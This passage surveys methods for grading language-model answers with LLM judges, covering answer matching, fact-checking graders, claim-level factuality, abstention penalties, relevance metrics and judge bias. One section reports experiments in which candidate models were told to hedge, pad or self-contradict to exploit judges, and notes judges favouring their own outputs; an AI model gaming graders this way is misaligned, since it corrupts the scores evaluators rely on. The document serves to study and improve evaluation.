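The two unclear cases come from gaps in the prompts. Chandak and colleagues allow additional correct answers in their prompt but also tell the judge not to assess correctness, so the judge has no clear rule for Geelong. Kapoor and colleagues state in their prompt that the answer must be correct, then ask only whether it is equivalent to the key. The string rule's weakness is its length limit, which for a two-word key rejects any answer longer than 17 words, even a correct one.

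Failing every answer that offers two candidates may be too harsh. Feng and colleagues' form gives such answers a score of only 0.25, but their annotators judged 69% of them correct. The form penalizes only some false additions. It penalizes "near Sydney" because the question is about location, but it would not penalize a wrong date for the character's first appearance.

Even the tone of the instructions can change a judge's scores. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) had Mistral Small 24B mark about 570 computer-science exam answers in several roles. Its average bias was −2.4 points as a neutral grader, +3.6 as a lenient one, −5.9 as a rigorous one and −6.9 as an exacting one. In the "strict" role, the judge effectively refused to grade, and its marks were 26 points too low on average. Readers therefore need to see the prompt to interpret a score.

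### Answer matching as a replacement for multiple choice

Chandak and colleagues call judging against a key "answer matching" and propose it as a replacement for multiple choice, where models can find the right option without knowing the answer. When they trained Qwen3 4B on the options alone, without the questions, it picked the right option 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%, and 83% of the time on a two-option version of TruthfulQA. For example, in one MMLU-Pro question about entropy, the correct option is "0" and the other nine all have the unit J/K.

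On the hard MATH problems also used to test judges without an answer key, multiple choice agreed poorly with the program's verdicts on a model's free-text answers, with a Scott's pi of 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model got credit for a problem it had failed in free text. Asking the model to accept or reject each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but it often credited the wrong problems, so its pi was only 0.43. Qwen3 1.7B, a very small judge, reached a pi of 0.97 when it had the key.

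For questions with answers in words, two of the researchers graded about 800 responses each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The finding that recent judges match answers about as consistently as people do is based on these grades. The grades are strong evidence about how well judges match answers to the key, but weaker evidence about whether those answers are true, because the questions were too specialized for the researchers to grade without the key. The researchers also kept only questions that both considered specific and that had a single right answer, which left 493 of 800 from MMLU-Pro and 126 of 198 from GPQA Diamond. Many of the law, psychology and history questions were removed. The results therefore apply to the questions where an answer that matches the key is most likely to be right.

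Switching from multiple choice to free text lowered accuracy on the remaining GPQA Diamond questions by more than 20%, to 60% for the best models, and changed the rank of several models. Evaluating free-text answers cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given options.

Answer matching was less dependable with earlier judges. Kapoor and colleagues compared the accuracy each grader reported with the accuracy people found on five MMLU subjects. The average error was 16.8 points for a substring check, 8.7 for GPT-3.5 and 4.5 for GPT-4, though GPT-4's error in philosophy was 14.5. Judges no longer need to be large for this task. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained a small text classifier that matched the best language-model judges it was compared with and was 88% to 99% accurate on three datasets left out of its training.

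Candidate models might also write answers that exploit a judge. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) told two models to write at length, to hedge when unsure, or to give the right answer first and contradict it later. All of these tactics lowered scores with three of the four judges. The fourth, Gemma 2 2B, was far too lenient and gave some sets of answers perfect scores. When judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, hedging turned a failing answer into a pass on at most 9% of GPQA questions. When they rated answers from 0 to 1, hedging raised the rating on 13% to 49% of the questions, counting even tiny increases.

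These results are encouraging, but the tactics changed the content of the answers. In one example, the plain answer gives the wavelengths as one ninth of hydrogen's, while the hedged answer gives them only as shorter by a factor related to the atomic number. A judge should fail the hedged answer, so the lower scores don't show how well judges resist hedging that leaves the information intact. Khatore and colleagues also used fixed instructions, and a model trained to maximize its score could find more effective tactics.

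### Checking facts when the key doesn't match

Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm to reduce the false rejections that incomplete keys cause. It accepts an answer that matches the key and looks for other evidence only when the answer doesn't match. A model writes up to three Wikipedia searches based on the question, and a second call turns the results into a short factual note. Neither step uses the candidate's answer, so a false answer can't steer the search toward pages that seem to support it.

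The judge then reads the question, key, note and answer, and fills in a form with five multiple-choice fields:

1. Does the response commit to one answer, several or none?
2. Is the answer equivalent to the key, more specific, coarser, partial or different?
3. If it doesn't match, does the note support it, contradict it or leave the matter open?
4. If it is different and the note leaves the matter open, is it correct according to the judge's own knowledge?
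5. Does the response say anything false about the very thing the question asks?

A program converts the choices into a score. A match gets 1. Otherwise, an answer gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. If the note does neither, a coarser answer gets 0.85 and a partial one gets 0.6, while a different one gets 0.75 if the judge believes it is correct, 0.5 if the judge is unsure and 0 if the judge believes it is wrong. A false statement about what was asked cuts the score to a quarter. The judge also estimates the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer, and this estimate makes up 10% of the final score.

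"Columbus" gets full marks because the note supports it. But "Cleveland" matches the outdated key, so it passes without being checked against the note, unless the judge catches the mistake in the fifth field. FactForm is therefore better at correcting false rejections than false acceptances.

Feng and colleagues tested FactForm on 998 new EVOUNA answers and had people label 400 of them by looking up the facts without seeing the answer key. The table shows the average score each grader gave to wrong answers and the average credit it withheld from correct ones. For yes-or-no graders, these are the false acceptance and false rejection rates. The last column combines the two, using the estimate that 64% of the answers were correct. All the language-model judges ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

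| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers | Bias in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% | −52 points |
| Answer contains a key | 5.8% | 28.4% | −16 |
| BEM | 39.5% | 15.3% | +4 |
| Judge with key, yes or no | 2.7% | 19.8% | −12 |
| Judge with key, five levels | 7.1% | 16.1% | −8 |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% | −3 |

FactForm withheld much less credit from correct answers than the key-based judges did, but gave more credit to wrong answers than the yes-or-no judge did. Its advantage came entirely from answers labelled incorrect in EVOUNA, while the yes-or-no judge was more accurate on those labelled correct. The sample contained equal numbers of each, so FactForm's advantage would be smaller on a dataset with more complete keys.

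About half of FactForm's improvement came from the facts in its notes rather than from its form. When Feng and colleagues gave the ordinary judges the same notes, the average of their two error rates fell from about 11.5% to 9.6%, compared with 7.7% for FactForm. The improvement also depended on the judge model. With GPT-6.1 Terra, on the answers that every grader scored, FactForm had a higher average error than the ordinary judges (7.1% compared with about 5%), though the difference could be due to chance.

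Fact-checking has its own errors. For a question about which number on the Beaufort wind scale is a gale, the correct answer was 8, but FactForm accepted 9 because a loosely worded note said that gales cover both. People also disagree about what is true. The two annotators' kappa was 0.85 on randomly chosen answers but 0.50 on answers where FactForm and the ordinary judges disagreed.

### When grading errors lead to the wrong confidence method

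Developers who want a model to answer only when it is likely to be right can use the model's stated confidence, or adjust it with a formula fitted to graded answers. To choose between these methods, they often compare Brier scores, where lower is better. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the label, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

In an example from Feng and colleagues, a model's answer was correct but worded differently from the key. The model's stated confidence was 1.00, and the adjusted confidence was 0.72. With the true label of 1 (correct), the squared errors are 0 and 0.08, so the stated confidence is better. Exact match labels the answer 0 (incorrect), which makes the errors 1.00 and 0.52, so the adjusted confidence looks better.

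Let $p_{ai}$ and $p_{bi}$ be the confidences that methods $a$ and $b$ give to answer $i$, $s_i$ the grader's score, $Y_i$ the true label and $w_i$ the answer's weight in the average. If $\Delta$ is method $a$'s Brier score minus method $b$'s, then

$$\Delta_s - \Delta_Y = -2\sum_i w_i\,(p_{ai}-p_{bi})(s_i-Y_i)$$

The left side is how far the grader's errors shift the comparison. An error has a larger effect the more the two methods' confidence differs, and none where it is the same. When exact match errs, it almost always marks a correct answer wrong, which favours the method that was less confident in that answer. The errors therefore add up when one method is consistently less confident than the other.

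In a pilot test with 141 answers, the methods selected using exact match seemed to beat the stated confidence by 0.239, but with human labels they were 0.103 worse. A system using these methods and accepting only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 would accept 57 fewer correct answers per 100 and only eight fewer wrong ones. On a new set of questions, the effect was much smaller (0.017) and could have been due to chance.

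The evidence against language-model judges is weaker. All three key-based judges selected the best method on the pilot answers but a worse one on the new questions. FactForm selected the best method on the new questions, but Feng and colleagues had used those questions to develop it. On the 998 EVOUNA answers, the judges and FactForm each selected a method that scored only 0.002 below the best.

### Scoring long answers claim by claim

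A long response can contain dozens of statements, so a single verdict hides how much of it is true. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a method that splits a response into short claims, checks each claim against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. For a response $y$ with claims $A_y$ and a source $C$,

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbf{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C]$$

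The model's score is the average over all the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues had people apply this method to biographies written by three systems of the time. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. The score doesn't measure what a response leaves out.

Scoring an answer by the share of its claims that are true is more practical than requiring every claim to be true. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 claims each. If a judge wrongly rejected 2% of true claims, independently, about half of flawless biographies would fail the stricter requirement ($0.98^{35} \approx 0.49$).

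The score depends on how the splitter divides the text. In the sentence "Mary I was Queen of England and Ireland from July 1553 to 1560", only the last date is wrong. The sentence scores 75% if it is split into four claims (England, Ireland, the start date and the end date), but 50% if it is split into two (her title and the dates of her reign). *DecMetrics* (2025) points out the more serious danger that a splitter may change a false statement into a true one, so that the response gets credit for something it didn't say.

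Current splitters seem to rarely misstate the original text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 responses and found one that did. Another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, for example because they used "he" instead of a name. Fifteen responses are too few to rule out problems with other kinds of writing. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found a different recurring problem, where the splitter leaves a complex statement whole and the judge may pass it because the evidence supports one part. A very short answer such as "Columbus" isn't a claim without its question, so the splitting prompt in *TriQua* (2026) allows the model to combine the two.

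A claim that the source doesn't support may still be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, and a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted only 13 of them. They inferred that another seven were false because the relevant pages didn't mention them. One of these was that an actor had donated to charity, which his page could easily omit. Of the rest, five were subjective, three were annotation errors, one was irrelevant, and one involved a mistake in Wikipedia. Answers about people with little coverage in the source may therefore get lower scores even when the claims are true.

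Evaluators can label these cases separately but still lose the distinction in the score. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has a judge label each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, then groups the last three as not supported. Min and colleagues also count irrelevant claims against a system. Leaving these claims out would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85% and ChatGPT's from 58.3% to about 65%, widening the gap between them from 13 points to about 21.

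The judge that checks the claims needs access to the source. Without it, ChatGPT as judge scored InstructGPT at 82.1%, almost double the human score of 42.5%. With retrieved passages, it gave 47.6%. Min and colleagues report an error below two points for their automatic method, but no single version achieved this for all three systems. The version that came within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT was off by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. That version judged individual claims less accurately than the ChatGPT judge did, but its averages for the first two systems were closer to the human scores because its errors in each direction mostly cancelled out.

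## Scoring informativeness and relevance

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that answers every question with "No comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness. The paper therefore also grades each answer for informativeness, meaning how much it reduces the uncertainty that the question raised.

One of their questions asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The two grades sort the possible answers into four groups:

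| | Informative | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| True | "The glass breaks." | "I have no comment." |
| False | "You will have seven years of bad luck." | "Mirrors are made of wood." |

The largest GPT-3 model gave the answer about bad luck. That answer counts as informative because a reader who believed it would consider the question settled. For the same reason, it is the most likely of the four to deceive someone.

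An answer can also be true but irrelevant. "A mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light" is about mirrors but doesn't answer the question. On a scale from 0 to 1, Lin and colleagues give such answers 0.2 for informativeness, barely more than the 0.1 they give "I have no comment". The grade also depends on the question. "I have no comment" gets full marks when the question is who won the 2032 presidential election, because nobody can answer it yet.

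The most truthful model in 2021 was GPT-3 175B with a "helpful" prompt, which told it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. It was truthful on 58% of the 817 questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. The published percentages are enough to work out all four groups:

| Source of answers | True (total) | True, informative | True, uninformative | False, informative | False, uninformative |
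|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, ordinary prompt | 20% | 18% | 2% | 79% | 0% |
| GPT-3 175B, helpful prompt | 58% | 21% | 37% | 42% | 0% |
| UnifiedQA 60M | 58% | 8% | 50% | 41% | 1% |
| A person with web access | 94% | 87% | 7% | 6% | 0% |

The helpful prompt raised GPT-3 175B's share of true answers by 38 points, but its share of answers that were both true and informative by only three. It mostly replaced false answers with uninformative ones, which is an improvement but doesn't mean the model could answer many more questions. On truthfulness alone, the model with this prompt was level with UnifiedQA 60M, which is almost 3,000 times smaller. Grading informativeness as well changes the ranking of the GPT-3 models. With the ordinary prompt, the 2.7B version gave more true answers than the 175B version (37% compared with 20%) but fewer that were both true and informative (14% compared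 with 18%).

### TruthfulQA's two judges

Lin and colleagues graded these answers themselves, then fine-tuned two copies of a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 as judges, one for truth and one for informativeness. They trained the truth judge on about 22,000 labelled answers, including 6,600 reference answers they had written and 15,500 answers from the models under test.

Lin and colleagues trained the judges on three of the four model families and tested them on the fourth to see whether they would work on a new kind of model. On the largest model in each family, the truth judge matched 90% to 96% of the human verdicts. The informativeness judge matched 85.1% on the largest UnifiedQA model, compared with 64.5% for a judge that labeled every answer informative. The training data always included all 817 questions, so the test doesn't show whether the judges work on new questions.

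The judges did worse on answers in an unfamiliar style. When GPT-3 answered in the style of a blog post, the truth judge's accuracy fell to 74.9%, and it classed 43.7% of the answers as true, while the human graders classed 35.7% as true. On the same answers, the informativeness judge was right 82.1% of the time, but calling every answer informative would have been right 87.0% of the time. On answers written by a person, the truth judge matched 89.6% of the verdicts, compared with the 94% it would have matched by calling every answer true.

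A combined score depends on both verdicts. If the two judges' errors were independent, both would be right on about 76% of answers at the accuracies for UnifiedQA, and on about 87% at the accuracies reported for the rebuilt judges.

### Credit for not answering

TruthfulQA treats a refusal as true but usually uninformative. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions with one answer each, and gives refusals a separate verdict. The judge marks a response correct if it contains the whole key without contradicting it, and incorrect if it contradicts the key in any way, even with a hedge. It marks a response "not attempted" if the response neither gives the whole key nor contradicts it.

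A small difference in a response can change its grade from "incorrect" to "not attempted". For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, the grading prompt counts "Malia" as incorrect, but it counts a response that names Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other child as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each verdict, and disagreed with the judge on two.

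To get a single number, they combine the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays closer to the lower value. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect ones and $n$ questions not attempted,

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}$$

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and doesn't attempt the other 40. It is right on 66.7% of its attempts and 40% of all questions, and its F-score is 80/160, or 0.5.

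The F-score still rewards some guessing. Each guess adds 1 to the denominator, and a correct guess also adds 2 to the numerator. Guessing therefore raises the expected F-score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, or 25% in this example. Wei and colleagues warn only that guessing helps when the model is at least 50% sure. If the model guesses on the 40 remaining questions and gets 12 right, its F-score rises to 0.52, but its wrong answers increase from 20 to 48.

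A fixed penalty for wrong answers removes this loophole. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $k$ points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above $k/(k+1)$.

Evaluators in 2026 use several scores of this kind and have not settled on one penalty. The index in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones, so $k$ is 1 and answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that answer from retrieved documents, sets $k$ at 4, which raises that threshold to 80%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed stating the required confidence in the prompt, so that the candidate model knows the rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold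 Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested a version in which an abstention scores the threshold $t$, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0.

The table shows these scores, in points per 100 questions, for the model in the example, the same model when it guesses, and a model that never answers.

| Score | 40 right, 20 wrong, 40 abstentions | 52 right, 48 wrong | 100 abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
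| Accuracy | 40 | 52 | 0 |
| F-score × 100 | 50 | 52 | 0 |
| Correct minus wrong | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong answers cost 4 | −40 | −140 | 0 |
| Abstentions earn 0.75 | 70 | 52 | 75 |

Accuracy and the F-score are higher when the model guesses on the 40 uncertain questions, while the other three scores are higher when it abstains on them. Under the last two, a model that never answers ranks first, because one that is right on two thirds of its attempts falls short of a 75% or 80% standard. This is reasonable if a wrong answer is that harmful, but it means a model can rank well without being useful. When Jackson and colleagues launched their benchmark in November 2025, a model that never answered would have come fourth out of 36.

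The penalty changed the order of real models too. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy at that launch, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index with 36% accuracy because it gave fewer wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right. This rate can be misleading by itself, since a model with 90 right answers, 10 wrong ones and no abstentions has a hallucination rate of 100%.

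Penalties also make the judge's errors change the score more. If the judge marks a wrong answer correct, the candidate's score is one point too high under plain accuracy, but five points too high when each wrong answer loses four points.

A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model follows the scoring rule. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, using a judge with SimpleQA's grading instructions. With the rule's threshold at 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the wording affected abstention much more than the threshold did. Moon cites an earlier test in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but scored worse at 0.75 and 0.9 than a model that always abstains.

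Other benchmarks include questions with no right answer among the options or in the evidence, so abstaining is sometimes correct. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports an abstention accuracy, which credits a right answer when one is available and an abstention when none is. It also reports the overall abstention rate and an F1 score for abstentions. *Twin Worlds* (2026) uses similar measures along with an older one, the Reliability Score. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) showed that the Reliability Score can reward wrong answers to unanswerable questions, so it shouldn't be used alone.

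Many well-known benchmarks still give no credit for "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes GPQA and MMLU-Pro among them.

### Long answers and F1 at K

The share of supported claims in a long answer has the same weakness as truthfulness, since a model can score 100% by making one safe claim. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE, 2024) splits an answer into claims and checks each one with a search engine. The accompanying score, F1 at K, also depends on the number of supported claims. *HalluLens* (2025) describes it as the harmonic mean of factual precision and recall.

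Here $K$ is the number of supported claims that the evaluator considers enough. For an answer with $S$ supported claims and $N$ unsupported ones,

$$P=\frac{S}{S+N},\qquad R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

Consider a short answer with 20 claims, all supported, and a long one with 80 claims, 60 of them supported:

| Answer | Precision | Recall, K = 64 | F1, K = 64 | F1, K = 20 |
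|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: 20 supported, 0 unsupported | 100% | 31% | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Long: 60 supported, 20 unsupported | 75% | 94% | 0.83 | 0.86 |

With $K$ at 64, the long answer scores much higher than the short one, despite its 20 unsupported claims. With $K$ at 20, the short answer gets a perfect score. Choosing $K$ therefore means deciding how much readers want to know, and the choice affects published results just as strongly. *HalluLens* cites scores for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 at $K$ = 64 and 66.4 at $K$ = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but its F1 at $K$ = 64 was only 73.5.

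Until an answer reaches $K$ supported claims, the formula simplifies to $2S/(S+N+K)$, which rewards guessing as SimpleQA's F-score does. An extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. If the short answer added 20 claims and only six were supported, its score would still rise from 0.48 to 0.50. Recall also counts every supported claim equally, so an answer can reach 64 supported claims with minor details and still omit the fact the reader needed.

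*FactAlign* (2024) uses F1 at 100 as its main score and asks the candidate for as many details and examples as possible, so that a model isn't penalized for being brief by habit. But the score then measures how much accurate detail the model can produce on request, not whether it chooses a sensible length. *FactAlign* also replaced SAFE's web search with a search of Wikipedia. The two methods' counts correlated at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. Since both methods are automatic, these figures don't show how well either matches human judgment.

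### Judging relevance

A relevance score measures whether an answer addresses the question, even if the answer is false. The simplest method is to give the judge a definition and a scale. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses separate prompts for relevance and fluency. The relevance judge is told to ignore grammar, style and persuasiveness, and the fluency judge is told not to penalize false claims.

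Even with definitions, judges may match experts only moderately well. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two judges with expert ratings of 320 news summaries, using Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. For relevance, which means including the important content, alpha was 0.48 for one judge and 0.52 for the other. For fluency, alpha was below zero for both judges.

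Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed an indirect method for systems that retrieve passages before answering. A language model sees only the answer and writes one or more questions that it could be answering. A second model converts these questions and the original into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. If $q$ is the original question and $q_1,\dots,q_n$ are the generated ones, the relevance score is their average cosine similarity:

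$$AR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{sim}(q,q_i)$$

The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If an answer is off topic or covers only part of the subject, the generated questions should differ from the original question and lower the score.

Fluent false answers can score high under this method. If the question is "What is the largest city in Ohio?" and the answer is "The largest city in Ohio is Cleveland", a model would probably reconstruct the question almost word for word, so the answer would score close to 1. From the correct answer, "Columbus", the model might write "Who crossed the Atlantic in 1492?", which would give a low score. Es and colleagues deliberately left factual accuracy out of their definition of relevance, so a high score for the Cleveland answer is not an error by their standard, but it becomes a problem when someone uses relevance as an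 easy substitute for correctness.

Es and colleagues tested the method on 50 questions about recent events. Each question had an ordinary answer and one that ChatGPT had been told to make incomplete. The method gave the higher score to the answer human annotators preferred in 78% of pairs. Agreement with the annotators was 52% when ChatGPT rated each answer from 0 to 10, and 40% when it chose the more relevant answer. The test shows that the method can often detect incomplete answers, but not how it handles answers that are complete, fluent and off the point.

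*ARES* (2023) trained judges for this kind of task and reported that they judged answer relevance more accurately than Ragas, by 14.4 points on average. The Ragas approach is still used, for example in *ragR* (2026), a package for the R programming language. Since cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the answer is relevant. *ragR* converts the scores to a three-point scale before comparing them with human ratings.

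*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much relevance and correctness can differ. Fifteen models answered 737 free-text legal questions without web access, and Ragas scored each answer for relevance and, separately, for correctness against an expert's answer. The table gives the average scores for four models.

| Model | Relevance | Correctness | Average length (words) |
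|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.792 | 0.451 | 137 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.758 | 0.447 | 132 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.742 | 0.428 | 150 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.824 | 0.340 | 72 |

Average relevance was between 0.73 and 0.82 for all 15 models, while no model scored above 0.451 for correctness. Qwen 2.5 72B had the highest relevance score but was among the less correct models. Across the 11,055 individual answers, the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.08, so relevance was almost useless for predicting correctness.

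One of the hardest questions was which magistrate wrote a 2024 ruling on the use of AI in court decisions. The models' average correctness on it was 0.07. A response that names the wrong magistrate still fully addresses the question, and a reader can't detect the mistake from the wording.

Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between relevance and correctness was −0.46, which suggests that models with more relevant answers were less correct. With so few models, this could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Answer length may also explain part of it. Models that wrote longer answers tended to score higher for correctness, probably because they included more of the expert's points. Longer answers also give the question-writing model more material beyond the original question, which could lower their relevance scores.

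Three quarters of each correctness score depends on how well the claims in the answer match those in the expert's answer, and one quarter on the overall similarity of the two texts. A correct answer therefore loses marks if it omits several of the expert's points, and even a false answer can earn some credit for resembling the expert's, so an average score below one half doesn't mean that fewer than half of the answers were right.

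### Whether judges keep the criteria apart

Manrique and colleagues used different procedures to score relevance and correctness, and used the expert's answer only for correctness. Many evaluators instead ask a judge for several scores in one reply, which makes it easier for one quality to influence the score for another. Chehbouni and colleagues describe this as a threat to discriminant validity, the requirement that a measure of one property not reflect another. They cite research in which judges confused fluency with relevance.

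Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, had judges compare answers from several models with answers from GPT-4. For each pair, the judge gave an overall preference and a preference on each of five criteria. The researchers then calculated how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, averaged over four judges:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
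|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The strong correlation between style scores and overall preference doesn't prove that style determined the preference. Models that give better answers may also write in a better style, or the judge may have formed an overall preference first and chosen a style score to match.

Feuer and colleagues got more direct evidence by altering the answers of the top-scoring model. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's overall score by 13%. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers in a sarcastic tone, with instructions to leave the factual claims alone, the score fell by 96%. Compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%. The changes differed in size, since the sarcasm ran through the whole answer and the factual error was in one place. Still,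 an evaluator would have learned little from these overall preferences about which answers were true.

The experiment is weaker evidence about judges that grade only correctness and have an answer key. The judges in the experiment had no key and had instructions to consider style. A judge that compares "Columbus" with a key has much less reason to consider tone.

The problem seems to persist in open-ended tasks. *Style over Substance*, a 2026 paper on conversations among several people, found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash agreed with human judgments only slightly more than chance (kappa 0.11 to 0.17). The judges could detect extreme changes of topic but otherwise responded mainly to style.

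Judges also differ in how closely their overall verdicts follow their own scores on the criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a test in which the criterion scores accounted for 74% of the variation in overall verdicts for GPT-4o mini, but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The remaining variation could come from preferences outside the rubric or from random noise.

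Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges grade student essays and measured the halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay makes its separate scores more alike than its strengths and weaknesses justify. Grading each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the effect. People show the effect too, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that it was stronger in the judges than in trained human raters using the same scoring scheme.

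*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025), an earlier paper with nearly the same title as the one on conversations, also found that scoring each dimension separately improved the verdicts of language-model judges, particularly on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowd workers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* uses one criterion per call in its main tests for the same reason. With five criteria, this takes five calls per answer instead of one.

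Scoring each criterion in a separate call reduces the halo effect but does not eliminate it, perhaps because the judge still reads the same polished or clumsy text each time. For short factual questions, an evaluator can first extract the answer from the response and send only that to the judge that grades correctness. The judge then does not receive the original wording or length, but a mistake in the extraction would become a mistake in the score.

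## What agreement with human graders shows

Developers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. This comparison comes from MT-Bench, for which Zheng and colleagues had both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six chat models' answers to 80 questions. On the opening question of each conversation, excluding ties, GPT-4 and a person picked the same winner 85% of the time, and two people did so 81% of the time. With ties included as a third verdict, those rates fell to 66% and 63%.

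GPT-4 agreed with individual people 85% of the time, but it may have agreed with the majority more often. Suppose each person independently picks the majority's favourite about 89% of the time. Two people then agree on 81% of pairs, and a judge that agrees with individuals on 85% of pairs must match the majority on about 94%. In this simple model, GPT-4 picks the majority's favourite more often than an average person does.

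But the 85% is an average over easy and hard comparisons. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models with very different win rates. An evaluator could therefore raise the agreement rate by adding weak models to the test, and the rate is lowest for the close comparisons that decide a ranking. GPT-4 also gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own answers a 25% higher one. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to tell whether self-preference caused these differences.

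### How far off a score can be

Let $t$ be a candidate model's true score, $\alpha$ the judge's false acceptance rate and $\beta$ its false rejection rate. Out of all the answers, the judge wrongly passes a share $(1-t)\alpha$ and wrongly fails a share $t\beta$. Both kinds of error reduce agreement with the true labels, but they move the score in opposite directions:

$$\text{agreement} = 1-(1-t)\alpha-t\beta$$

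$$\text{bias} = (1-t)\alpha-t\beta$$

The invented judge in the first worked example, with $\alpha$ at 30% and $\beta$ at 5%, had 90% agreement and a bias of +2 points. Other judges with 90% agreement would give the same candidate very different scores:

| Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Agreement | Judge's score (true score 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 6% | 4% | 90% | 82% |
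| 5% | 5% | 90% | 80% |
| 0% | 10% | 90% | 70% |

The bias is largest when all the judge's errors are of one kind. With agreement $r$, it can be anything from $-(1-r)$ to $1-r$, and Dorner and colleagues prove that both extremes are possible for almost any candidate. The upper extreme requires only that the true score $t$ be at most $r$, so that there are enough wrong answers for the judge to pass. The lower extreme requires only that $t$ be at least $1-r$, so that there are enough correct answers for the judge to fail. At 90% agreement, both extremes are possible for any true score between 10% and 90%.

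In practice, a judge's bias can come close to these limits. The judge of answers about statutes agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, which allows a bias of up to 11.7 points, and its bias was almost −10 points.

Comparing two models doubles the possible error. Suppose their true scores are 60% and 79%, and the judge agrees with the true labels on 90% of each model's answers. If its errors are all false acceptances for the weaker model and all false rejections for the stronger one, it scores them 70% and 69%, and ranks the weaker model first. With an agreement rate of $r$, the order is certain to be right only if the gap is more than $2(1-r)$, which is 20 points here. For models two points apart, agreement would have to be above 99% on each.

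### Why rankings usually hold up better

This is a worst case, because the judge has to be as lenient as possible with one model and as strict as possible with the other. If a judge has the same two error rates for every candidate, its expected score is

$$\alpha+(1-\alpha-\beta)\,t$$

The judge's score rises with the true score whenever $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1, so the ranking is right even though the scores are wrong. With error rates of 30% and 5%, the models at 60% and 79% would score 69% and about 81%. The gap shrinks from 19 points to 12, so the evaluator needs more questions to be sure of it.

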